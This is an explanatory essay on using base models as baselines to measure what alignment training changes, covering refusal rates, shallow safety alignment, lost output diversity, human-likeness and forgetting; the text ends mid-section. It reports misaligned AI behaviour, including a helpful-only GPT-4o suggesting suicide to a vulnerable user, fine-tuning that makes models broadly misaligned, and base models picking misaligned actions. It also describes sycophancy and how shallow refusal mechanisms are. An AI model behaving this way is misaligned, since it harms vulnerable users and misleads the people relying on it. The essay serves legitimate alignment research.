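# Base models as baselines in alignment research: why they are needed and how to choose one

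## Base models, aligned models and what a baseline measures

A base model is a large language model that has finished pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word of a text, but has not yet been trained to behave as an assistant. The chatbots most people know are aligned models, which developers make by training base models further on example answers, judgements of which answers people prefer, and tasks with checkable results. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call all training after pretraining "post-training" in their standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*. "Aligned" here means that a model has gone through such training, whether or not the training worked.

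Alignment researchers compare a base model with its aligned version to find out what the further training changed. They use the base model as the baseline and subtract its score from the aligned model's score.

### From text to assistant

During pretraining the model processes trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss

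loss = −Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t)

which is high when the model gave little probability to the token that actually followed. Nobody has to label anything, since the text already contains the right answers. What comes out is a program that continues text, and it treats an instruction as one more text to continue, as Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, explains in a guide for researchers.

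*How language models are trained* (2026), a teaching page from the University of New Mexico, shows how Ministral-3-8B-Base, a small model from the French company Mistral, responded to the prompt "List three causes of World War I." The model produced a page from a homework-help website, with user names, ID numbers and posting times. The instruct version of the same model, which has been through post-training, treats such a prompt as a request and answers it, typically with unrequested headings, bold type and numbered lists.

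A base model that gives a poor answer may still have the relevant knowledge. In an example from the RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, Llama 3.1 405B Base continues "The president of the United States in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then runs straight on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares this with the reply of Tülu 3 405B, an assistant made from the same base model, which names Bush and stays on the subject. Because both models give the right name, a test that scores only the fact will show no improvement from post-training here, while one that scores the whole reply may show a large improvement. The lecture adds that base models have recently become more flexible, so the contrast may be milder with newer ones.

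Part of the reason is midtraining, a shorter stage at the end of base-model training that uses selected data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the three training stages that produced a family of base models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used as many as 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining added 100 billion, chosen to improve code, mathematics and question answering, and included some instruction data. The final stage, on long documents, used 50 billion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and 100 billion for the 32-billion-parameter model.

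Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects instructions paired with good responses and trains the model on them with the same next-token loss used in pretraining. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, was trained on roughly 13,000 human-written demonstrations. According to Barolo, modern systems often use millions, many of them synthetic.

Demonstrations teach a model how to respond, but they contain no comparison between a good response and a slightly worse one. Preference alignment supplies that. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators rank several responses to the same prompt, a separate reward model learns to predict their rankings, and the language model then trains to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the reward model. For each pair of a chosen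 and a rejected response it minimises

loss = −log σ(β [r(chosen) − r(rejected)])

where r is the log-probability of a response under the model in training minus its log-probability under a frozen reference copy, β is a scaling constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the chosen response over the rejected one more strongly than the reference does. The reference is normally the SFT checkpoint (a checkpoint is the saved weights of a model at one point in training), so DPO has a baseline built into it.

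Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human judgement with a program. The program might compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run the model's code against tests, and the training reinforces the attempts that pass. Both the reasoning and the chat versions of Olmo 3 went through SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, base training took about 47 days on the developers' cluster and post-training took about nine, including repeated runs to find good settings. Alignment training is thus much shorter than base training, which is one reason to suspect that much of what an assistant can do comes from base training.

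### Baseline and gain

Researchers can test that suspicion by subtraction. The gain from training is

gain = score(tuned) − score(baseline)

where both models take the same test. The tuned model's score alone is not enough, because it mixes what post-training did with everything the model brought along from pretraining. If an assistant gets 70% on a test, its base model might have scored 30% or 69%, and these would be very different stories about alignment training.

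A real case makes the point for safety. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study of how narrow training can spoil a model's general behaviour, covers a "helpful-only" version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose developers filtered refusals out of its post-training data and rewarded it for answering every query. On the study's misalignment questions *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gives this model a score of 7%. Suppose that the ordinary, safety-trained GPT-4o scored a perfect zero. Anyone who saw only the zero might credit safety training with the whole of the model's good conduct, when on these questions it could account for seven points at most. (The helpful-only model has had plenty of post-training, so it is a baseline for safety training in particular and could not stand in for a base model.)

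Ideally, a researcher would compare a model with the same model without the training being studied. The base model comes close to that. It has the same architecture and pretraining text, and post-training started from its weights. A model from another developer would differ in all three. There is also some evidence that the base model and its post-trained version remain closely related internally. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out that sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into separate features, typically still work when trained on a pretrained model and applied to its post-trained version.

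The measured effect of alignment training still depends heavily on which checkpoint is the baseline. *How2Everything* (2026) tracks models through training on How2Bench, a test of writing how-to procedures. OLMo 2 1B, an earlier and smaller relative of Olmo 3, scored 1.59 at the end of pretraining, 6.39 after midtraining, and 5.96 as a finished instruct model. The instruct model therefore scored 4.37 points higher than the checkpoint at the end of pretraining, but 0.43 points lower than the final base model, the checkpoint after midtraining. The 0.43-point drop is small enough that it may be noise. The 4.37-point gain is the combined effect of midtraining and post-training, and it would be badly wrong to attribute it to alignment training, since all of the improvement came during midtraining.

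An alignment tax is the general ability a model loses in alignment training. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define it as the pretrained model's score on a set of general tests minus the safety-trained model's score on the same tests. They suspect that safety updates overwrite parameters that older skills depend on, but they allow for other causes, including poor training data, badly tuned refusals and benchmark sensitivity. If benchmark sensitivity explains the drop, the model might have lost no ability at all. Their experiments start with the Instruct versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which had already been through post-training, rather than with pretrained models. The results therefore measure how scores change when an assistant receives additional safety training.

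### Unaligned and misaligned

A base model is unaligned, meaning it has had no alignment training, whereas "misaligned" describes how a model behaves. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a system misaligned when its behaviour diverges from what its developers or users intended. This definition is so broad that every base model is misaligned nearly all the time, as when a user asks for three causes of a war and gets a page of timestamps. For comparing models, it is more useful to call a model misaligned only if it tends to act badly, for instance by deceiving people or encouraging harm.

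In the narrower sense, a model can be aligned without safety training. The helpful-only GPT-4o had none, and its 7% came from a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. That is a grave failure, but the model showed no general tendency to behave badly across the questions. When the researchers fine-tuned it on incorrect answers, it became broadly misaligned. Models that had been through safety training became misaligned to much the same degree, so that training did not prevent the problem.

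Loose use of the word "base" can hide what training a baseline model has had. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), fine-tuning a model on wrong advice about cars, careers or education raises the share of misaligned answers above 40%. The starting model, which one caption calls the base model, gives aligned answers more than 95% of the time, but it is OLMo 3 7B-SFT, a checkpoint that has already had supervised fine-tuning. A reader who took "base" to mean "pretrained only" would conclude that an unaligned model gives aligned answers that often, and the experiment provides no evidence for that.

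### Whose behaviour does a base model show?

It is also hard to say how a base model behaves, because to predict its training text it has to model the many people and characters whose words appear there, including novelists, forum users, politicians and fictional robots. Marks and colleagues give an example from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote part of a story about a man whose former colleague asks him to recommend her for a job he also wants. He gives her a lukewarm recommendation. The model was writing a plausible character, so the story isn't evidence that the model itself is disloyal.

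On their account, post-training selects one character, the Assistant, from this large cast and refines it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) similarly describes the process as teaching a base model to play a particular part. A prompt can partly achieve the same effect without training. If a researcher formats the input as a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant, perhaps preceded by sample conversations (an early study used fourteen), the most likely continuation is a helpful reply, and the base model becomes a rudimentary assistant.

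A base model's score for honesty or harmfulness depends on the kind of speaker the prompt implies. The aligned model's measured gain over the base model therefore changes with the prompt, even when both models' weights stay fixed. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) notes that the model's distribution over characters is uneven, so a prompt that leaves the speaker open still favours some speakers over others and does not produce a neutral average of humanity.

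Alignment research is most interested in how a base model behaves when it speaks as an AI assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "alignment prior" for the range of aligned and misaligned behaviours a base model draws from when a prompt gives it a particular role. In the paper's tests, a base model in the role of an AI assistant picked the misaligned one of two possible actions 45% of the time. Adding accounts of well-behaved AI to the pretraining data lowered that rate to 9%. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the 45% is weak evidence of bad tendencies, though the average could hide strong leanings in opposite directions on different questions.

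Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete the idea of a cast of characters is. If it is nearly complete, a well-chosen prompt should remove much of the difference between a base model and its aligned descendant, but no prompt will do so if post-training also builds something new. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* reports that post-trained models can recognise when they are generating a text themselves and that base models cannot, which may be evidence of something new. The paper interprets this as recognition of the Assistant character, however, so the finding is compatible with either view.

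### Which stage did it?

Even a well-measured gain has a limit. A comparison of the base model with the finished assistant gives the total effect of post-training, and the total is a sum:

score(final) − score(base) = [score(SFT) − score(base)] + [score(DPO) − score(SFT)] + [score(final) − score(DPO)]

where the last bracket is the contribution of RLVR. Someone who has only the two end models cannot recover the terms. A total of zero is compatible with three stages that did nothing, and equally with a rise of ten points in SFT that preference alignment then wiped out.

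*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) illustrates how much a total might hide. Yuan took a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already had SFT, trained it further with a form of DPO, and tested it on three tasks involving company filings. Over eight runs, accuracy at extracting details from a passage barely changed (−0.55 points), while accuracy at writing structured tool calls fell by 3.52 points. On the third task, which requires replying with only one of five fixed labels, accuracy fell by 30 points. Most of the preference pairs favoured long analytical answers, which are very different from a bare label, but Yuan does not claim that this caused the drop.

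All three figures use the SFT checkpoint as the baseline, so they isolate the effect of the preference stage. Yuan's SFT data included the labels used in the label task. A model not trained on those labels would probably have done poorly on the task, and comparing against it might have shown a sizable gain from post-training as a whole, hiding the 30-point loss from the preference stage.

Researchers can estimate what each training stage contributed by scoring the checkpoints between the base model and the final model, where they exist. Ettinger and colleagues released a checkpoint for the end of every stage of Olmo 3. For Qwen 3 32B, a close competitor, not even the base model is public. Stage-by-stage scores need careful interpretation because the stages depend on one another. Ettinger and colleagues found that preference training (DPO) prepares a model to learn more from the reinforcement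 learning (RLVR) that follows. A researcher who subtracts the score before RLVR from the score after it therefore credits RLVR with all of the later improvement, including any part it could not have achieved without DPO. To separate the two effects, a researcher has to train a model that skips a stage, as Ettinger and colleagues did with Olmo 3 RL-Zero, which goes directly from the base model to RLVR.

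## What alignment training adds and what it removes

Base models refuse some dangerous requests, so it is a serious mistake to credit an assistant's whole refusal rate to post-training. Refusal looks like the clearest product of alignment training because developers write refusals into the training data and annotators reward them, while next-token prediction includes no explicit objective to refuse.

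### Refusals in models nobody trained to refuse

In 2024 a team of interpretability researchers gave 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public collection of such requests, to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and their chat versions. The team presented each instruction as a user's turn in a conversation and had the model choose the most probable token at every step. On average the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat models refused 90%. Post-training therefore added 42 points, less than half the 90 points one would get by assuming that base models never refuse.

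A program scored responses by checking whether they opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", "As an AI" or "I'm sorry". This method is quick and repeatable, but it misses refusals that use other words or come after a few sentences, and it counts an apology followed by full compliance as a refusal. Base models write less predictably than assistants, so the program probably misses more of their refusals. The team read through completions as a check.

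The score also doesn't distinguish between very different kinds of refusal. LLaMA 1 tended to refuse bluntly, often claiming that it did not understand or could not help, and sometimes just repeated the instruction. Its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. To tell whether a model recognises harm or is unhelpful about everything, a researcher also needs its refusal rate on harmless requests. The 48% figure applies only to these models and prompts, since the wording of the prompt affects the rate and some of the refusals may imitate chatbot transcripts that leaked into the pretraining text.

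Post-training may strengthen something already in the base model or build something new that looks similar. The same team took the difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful and on harmless instructions, and added it to the base model's activity while the base model answered. The refusal rate on harmful requests rose above 88%, whether the difference came from the base model or from its chat version. The team concluded that chat training mostly reinforces a mechanism the base model already has in Qwen and Gemma, but the results for LLaMA 1 were less clear.

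*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports evidence for something closer to the opposite view. It separates a model's representation of moral content from the internal signal that triggers a refusal. The representation forms during pretraining, and post-training rotates it once, by about 40 degrees, with no further change. The refusal signal has a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest forerunner in the base model, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 an unrelated one. That is about twice the similarity expected by chance, so the base model has only a weak precursor. Both findings could hold if a base model refuses through one mechanism and its chat version mainly through another, a difference that refusal rates would not reveal. Still, an entirely new mechanism seems unlikely, because a direction taken from a chat model also works in its base model.

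Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes, calls for the same caution, because it too could have begun in pretraining.

### The first few tokens

Supplying the first few words of a refusal can make a base model look safe. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) tested the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on 330 harmful instructions, first on their own and then with the opening words of a refusal supplied for them to continue. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was harmful, and the table gives the percentage that were.

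| Opening supplied | Llama 2 base | Llama 2 chat | Gemma base | Gemma chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 0 | 85.4 | 2.1 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 0 | 8.7 | 0 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 0 | 2.7 | 0 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 0 | 14.1 | 0 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 0 | 3.9 | 0 |

Starting the Gemma base model's response with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowers its rate of harmful answers from 85.4% to 1.0%, below the chat model's 2.1% without the added opening. Presumably the base model has learned from ordinary text that people who begin this way seldom go on to give the requested instructions. The chat models produce such openings by themselves, and Llama 2's chat model began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases.

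The result shows that opening with a refusal is enough to make the rest of an answer safe, but not that post-training works by supplying that opening. The researchers supplied the refusal every time, and a base model given the same opening would probably also refuse a harmless request, such as one for a cake recipe. The chat model has to choose when to refuse, and the table doesn't test that choice.

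For that, Qi and colleagues compared the two models' predictions token by token. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which at position k of an answer is

KL(k) = Σ p_aligned(v) · log [p_aligned(v) / p_base(v)]

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and both probabilities are conditional on the same prompt and the same first k − 1 tokens of the answer. It is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as the aligned model favours tokens the base model thought unlikely. Suppose there were only two possible tokens, one that starts a refusal and one that does not. If the aligned model gives the refusal 96% and the base model gives it 30%, the divergence is about 1.0. If later in the answer the two models give some token 90% and 85%, it is about 0.01.

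The researchers fed both models the 330 instructions, each followed by a harmful answer written in advance, and computed the divergence at each position. In both families it was far higher over the first few tokens than later. The probability of a whole harmful answer h to a prompt x is a product,

p(h | x) = p(first token | x) × p(the rest | x, first token)

and training can make the product tiny by shrinking the first factor while leaving the second much as the base model had it. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. Their measurement does follow a path that the chat model would almost never take by itself, so it describes the model off its usual course.

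One explanation for why alignment training mostly changes the start of an answer is the training data. People who write demonstrations don't start a harmful answer and then break off to refuse, and in RLHF the model trains on its own responses, which soon open with refusals. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a theoretical reason that covers both SFT and DPO. Once an answer has begun as a refusal, the base model already predicts the rest with near certainty, and training barely changes near-certain predictions. (The slope of a token's probability with respect to its own raw score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.99.) Most of the learning therefore happens at the start of the answer, where the base model's predictions are less certain. The argument depends on assumptions about the base model, but it fits the measurements.

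This shallowness is not inevitable. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 chat further on 256 examples in which a refusal interrupts a harmful answer, along with ordinary instructions, and the divergence at later positions rose sharply. The model's win rate on a general helpfulness test fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Later work has mostly upheld the finding for ordinary chat models but found exceptions among models that reason before answering. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains a model to reason about safety, and reports that its divergence from the base model stays high throughout the answer on safety prompts and very low on general ones. The low divergence on general prompts matters as much as the high divergence on safety prompts, because divergence measures only how much a model has changed, and a model reduced to gibberish would also score high. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four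 open reasoning models in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* and found that holding the written reasoning fixed removes much of the variation in whether the model refuses. In models trained on another model's reasoning, small differences in the first sentence of that reasoning can determine whether the model refuses. Refusal can therefore still be determined early in the reasoning, well before the visible answer.

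*ShallowDefend* (2026) has a model assess a request before answering it, and its results show how a base model can be a misleading baseline. Both the safety-aligned model and an unaligned counterpart differ sharply from the base model from the first token onwards, because the base model starts answering immediately and the other two do not. A comparison with only the base model would therefore show a large, deep divergence, all of which might be mistaken for an effect of safety alignment. Comparing the aligned model with its unaligned counterpart shows a narrower divergence that spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision, and then fades.

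At least part of the measured divergence from a base model is also a change in style and layout. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) counts the tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. In harmful contexts there were about 45 at the first three positions and 35 beyond the fifteenth, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless ones. The paper treats these tokens as places where alignment training is unfinished. But each model's probabilities add up to one, so if two models differ at all, the base model must give some tokens a higher probability. The most frequent of these tokens in the paper were punctuation and formatting.

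### Fewer different answers

Alignment training also takes things away, and without the base model nobody would know they had been there. Variety is the best-documented loss. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, drew ten answers to each of 200 questions from the base and instruct versions of Qwen3-14B. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. A program then grouped similar answers, using the overlap

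J(A, B) = (letter pairs in both A and B) / (letter pairs in either)

and putting two answers in one cluster when J reached 0.4. The base model's ten answers fell into 9.26 clusters on average, the instruct model's into 3.58. On 28.5% of the questions all ten instruct answers landed in a single cluster, compared with 1% for the base model. This has a practical cost, because a common way to detect a model's uncertainty is to ask it several times and see whether the answers agree. A model that always agrees with itself gives such a method nothing to work with.

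The gap of 5.68 clusters between the base model (9.26) and the instruct model (3.58) depends heavily on the length limit for answers, which was 40 tokens, or roughly two sentences. When Liu raised the limit on 50 of the questions, the instruct model's count rose from 3.02 clusters at 40 tokens to 7.46 at 100 and 8.30 at 200. Ten answers can form at most ten clusters, so the base model can lead by at most 1.7 on those questions at 200 tokens. Some of that rise is mechanical, since longer texts overlap less in their letter pairs. The measure can also understate the gap, because it treats paraphrases as different answers. On the full set of 790 questions, 40% of an aligned model's answer sets formed a single cluster when compared by letter pairs, but 79% did when a second program compared their meanings. The instruct model does vary less than the base model, but the 5.68 figure applies only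 to short answers compared by letter pairs.

There is a deeper problem with counting variety in a base model, which is that nonsense is extremely varied. Liu says that the base model's answers were meaningful, but this is a judgement from reading samples. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, dealt with the problem by counting only outputs that pass a quality check. In its simplest form their score is

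effective diversity = (number of different valid outputs) / (number of outputs sampled)

They applied the idea to 108 open-ended programming tasks. A program is valid if it runs without error and returns something on every test input, and two programs are the same if they return the same results. For example, a base model that writes ten programs, two of them valid and different from each other, would score 0.2. A tuned model that writes ten programs, nine of them valid but only four of those different, would score 0.4, even though it repeats itself more.

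On a measure of diversity that ignored quality, the base version of Llama 3.1 scored highest, but very few of its programs were valid. When the measure took validity into account, the preference-tuned models scored higher than both the base and SFT models because they produced many more valid programs. Their valid programs were still less varied than those of the other models.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much of the lost variety was just error in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. They took 16 outputs per prompt and computed the average difference in meaning between them, first over all outputs and then over the correct ones only. If training had only removed mistakes, the second calculation should show no loss. On IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, 83% of the loss remained. On mathematics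 57 to 64% remained, on one coding test 38%, and on another less than 10%. So whether a base model's variety is worth having depends on the task and can't be judged from a single figure for lost diversity.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model solved 56% of the problems on one attempt and the finished reasoning model solved 93%. Given 16 attempts, every model in the study got at least one right answer on 94 to 97% of the problems. Taking the most common of the 16 answers improved the base model's accuracy by 24% and the reasoning model's by 0.4%. On this test, post-training seems mainly to have made the model do reliably what the base model could already do some of the time, which left little to gain from extra attempts.

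Comparing samples with each other can also miss variety within one answer. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) notes that aligned models write longer responses, which may combine several views that a base model would spread across many responses. Its hypothesis is that alignment removes mostly low-quality information. Given the Olmo 3 figures, this looks about right for some coding tasks but too favorable to alignment for instruction following.

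### Predicting what people do

Social scientists increasingly use language models, almost always assistants, as stand-ins for human participants. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested this practice on Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. They gave a model each session up to the point where the participant responds and scored it by −log p(the response the participant gave), so lower is better.

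Post-trained models were worse at predicting people than their base models in nearly every pair across the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. The average gap (Cohen's d, the difference in units of standard deviation) was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models extended to images. The usual rule of thumb calls 0.2 a small effect, so the finding is more notable for its consistency than its size. The gap also seems to be growing. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

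Binz and colleagues found that models predict human choices less accurately after post-training. Overconfidence can't fully explain this drop. If post-training only made models too sure of themselves, they would fail to reproduce the noise in human choices, but their top guesses would stay the same and their accuracy would not fall.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, have a more specific account. They start from a known result about reinforcement learning that rewards good responses and penalises drift from a starting model π₀. The best policy under those terms is

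π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where r is the reward for response y and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model expects 60% of people to cooperate and 40% to retaliate, and annotators' approval gives cooperation one extra unit of reward. With β = 0.5, retaliation drops from 40% to about 8%. Where reward favours the option that most people don't choose, the same formula can also flip the model's top guess, which would fit the fall in accuracy. (In practice π₀ is usually the SFT checkpoint, so the formula leaves out whatever SFT did.)

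If that is right, alignment should worsen predictions where people bluff and hold grudges, and improve them where people act as a textbook recommends. Shapira and colleagues tested 120 pairs of base and aligned models on 10,050 human decisions in repeated games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and cooperation. They measured how well the probability each model gave to a choice correlated with what the person did. The base model had the higher correlation in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. But the aligned model predicted better in 57 of 71 comparisons on games played only once, and in 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. The reversal also appears within the bargaining game, where aligned models predicted better in 61 of 93 comparisons in the first round and base models in 82 of 86 from the second round on.

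That pattern rules out a general loss of ability, which would have made the aligned models worse everywhere. The prompt format doesn't explain the result either, because the base models still won about five to one both when the two models got plain text and when they got the chat format, which only the aligned model had been trained on.

The two studies partly disagree, since Binz and colleagues found a loss in every domain they examined, including simple choices. Different scoring methods may explain some of the disagreement. A model can score well on correlation by ranking situations correctly, even if its probabilities are far too extreme, but a log-probability score penalizes every confident miss, and aligned models tend to be confident. The aligned model may be better for ranking choices in a one-off decision, but a researcher who wants realistic proportions should probably still try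 the base model.

### Forgetting, counted question by question

When an assistant scores the same as its base model on a knowledge test, it is natural to conclude that it has lost nothing. It may equally have forgotten some answers and gained as many others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, follow each question separately. Forgetting, F, is the share of questions a model gets right before a training stage and wrong after it. Backward transfer, BT, is the share it gets wrong before and right after. The ordinary gain is the difference between them:

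accuracy after − accuracy before = BT − F

Multiple-choice tests complicate this, because a lucky guess before training and an unlucky one after it look exactly like forgetting. Assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options. Wrong answers are then (k − 1)/k of all its guesses, so a model with accuracy a has got (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the questions right by luck. The forgetting to expect from chance alone is

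F_chance = [(1 − a_before)/(k − 1)] × (1 − a_after)

and the corrected figure is F − F_chance, or zero if that is negative. The correction for backward transfer works the same way with before and after swapped.

Suppose a model scores 70 on a test of 100 four-option questions both before and after training, but loses 12 correct answers and gains 12 others. Lucky guesses account for 0.3/3 = 10% of the questions, so the forgetting expected from chance, F_chance, is 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%. Subtracting this from the observed 12% gives a corrected forgetting of 9%, even though the average score is unchanged.

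The correction is probably too small, though. It multiplies the share of lucky guesses by the error rate over all questions, 30% here, which assumes that the guessed questions are no harder than the rest. A model that still doesn't know those answers and guesses again at random will miss 75% of them. Chance would then produce 7.5% apparent forgetting, leaving 4.5% in the example instead of 9%. However, a model that is unsure between two options tends to choose the same one each time, so its answers change by chance less often. Corrected forgetting of a few per cent is best treated as compatible with no forgetting.

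Harmon and colleagues applied the method to almost 30 pairs of models and about 100 subtests. They classed forgetting below 10% as low and forgetting from 10 to 20% as moderate. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, worst on culture and general knowledge, but clearly improved mathematics. Training base models to reason caused similar forgetting and larger gains. Forgetting was usually lower in bigger models. These losses are much milder than the catastrophic forgetting that much of the earlier literature reports.

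Even the corrected figure does not necessarily show that the models lost knowledge. The base models were given a few worked examples in their prompts and the tuned models were not, so the test conditions differed slightly. Some of the worst apparent forgetting came from models that ignored the requested format, such as one trained on code that answered with a number when the test required a letter. Harmon and colleagues make the same point, and add that many of the gains probably reflect knowledge the base model already had but failed to show when asked.

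### Which part of post-training was responsible?

Most of these comparisons measure only the total effect of post-training, but researchers often attribute that effect to something narrower. Using pairs from the same provider isolates the effect of post-training as a whole, which could include a lot of mathematics and code along with any alignment training, yet Shapira and colleagues write that it isolates the effect of alignment.

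Liu attributes the loss of variety to DPO, based on Zephyr, a Mistral-based assistant with public checkpoints. Zephyr's average number of answer clusters fell from 9.28 in the base model to 8.63 after SFT and 8.01 after DPO, so the two stages removed almost the same amount. The argument for blaming DPO relies on how often all ten answers fell into one cluster, which rose from 1.5% to 4.0%, or from three to eight of the 200 questions. In a second lineage, Tülu 3, the average was 9.46 in the base model, 9.02 after SFT and 9.31 at the end, so little variety was lost overall and the later stages partly reversed the drop from SFT. Qwen3-14B, the model with the large gap, has no public SFT checkpoint, so nobody outside its developer can say which stage produced that gap.

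The Olmo 3 lineages suggest that the question "which stage?" may be poorly framed. Karouzos and colleagues compared the reasoning lineage (Think) with the chat lineage (Instruct). Both go through the same training stages, but with different data. The figures are changes in diversity of meaning, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained |
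|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

In the Think lineage, SFT appears to cause all the loss of diversity, and DPO appears harmless largely because little diversity was left to remove. The SFT data for that lineage came from only two teacher models. The Instruct lineage drew on more sources, and DPO appears to remove far more diversity there. The Instruct figure for SFT is easy to misread because that model started from the Think model after SFT, rather than from the base. Its own SFT stage raised diversity from 38% of the base model's level to 62%. Models that went straight from the base to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, but solved only 50 to 61% of the GSM8K problems.

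Refusal also depends on the training method. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three models to refuse using SFT, SFT on written safety reasoning, and a form of preference optimisation. The methods produced different internal computations, and training on reasoning produced a distinct kind of computation in all three models.

The clearest evidence that post-training is not in itself to blame comes from the study of human-likeness. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a language model further trained on records of human behaviour in psychology experiments. On tasks absent from that training, it predicted human behaviour better by 0.28 standard deviations, about twice the average loss they found in reasoning models.

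## Which model to compare with, and how the choice changes the gain

Researchers can compare a tuned model with at least five others to learn what alignment training did, and each comparison helps them answer a different question.

| Baseline | What it is | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw base | The base model, given the test prompt and nothing else | What did all the training after the base model do? |
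| Prompted base | The same base model, with instructions or examples that make it answer as an assistant | What did training do that a prompt could not? |
| SFT checkpoint | The model after supervised fine-tuning | What did the later stages do? |
| Matched control | A model with the same kind and amount of training, minus one ingredient | What did that ingredient do? |
| Previous release | The assistant people use now | What will users notice? |

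The raw base model and the prompted base model have the same weights. Prompting takes almost no effort, so a developer who claims that training gave a model a new ability should show that a prompt could not have produced the same behaviour in the base model.

The previous release is the natural baseline for a customer deciding whether to upgrade. A researcher can learn little about alignment training from that comparison, because a new release often has a new base model too, and the comparison then mixes the effects of the base model and the training.

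### A worked example

All the scores in this example are invented. A tuned model gets 80 out of 100 on a test. Its raw base gets 40, the same base model with a good prompt gets 62, and the SFT checkpoint gets 74. The gain as defined so far is absolute. There are two other common ways to express it:

relative gain = (tuned − baseline) / baseline

share of errors removed = (tuned − baseline) / (100 − baseline)

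| Baseline | Score | Absolute gain | Relative gain | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw base | 40 | 40 points | 100% | 67% |
| Prompted base | 62 | 18 points | 29% | 47% |
| SFT checkpoint | 74 | 6 points | 8% | 23% |

All nine figures correctly describe the same model, so its developer could accurately announce that training doubled the score, and a critic could accurately reply that preference training added 6 points.

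The prompt alone raises the base model's score from 40 to 62, so 22 of the 40 points gained required no training. Those points still matter to users, who get them from the tuned model without writing the prompt, but they aren't evidence that training taught the model anything it could not do before.

There is no fixed rate for converting the gain over one baseline into the gain over another. *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on a language model of that name, gives scores after midtraining, after SFT and after a final preference stage. On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the scores were 66.8, 73.2 and 75.5, so the final model gained 8.7 points over the midtraining checkpoint but only 2.3 over the SFT checkpoint. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the scores were 50.4, 50.7 and 57.3, and the two gains were almost equal, at 6.9 and 6.6. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition,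 the scores were 47%, 53% and 70%. These match 14, 16 and 21 correct answers out of 30, so the whole gain from SFT may amount to two problems.

A gain over the SFT checkpoint also depends on what SFT put there. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on survey questions to which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers. They measured its leaning with an agreement score:

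agreement = (answers matching the Democratic majority) / (answers matching either party's majority)

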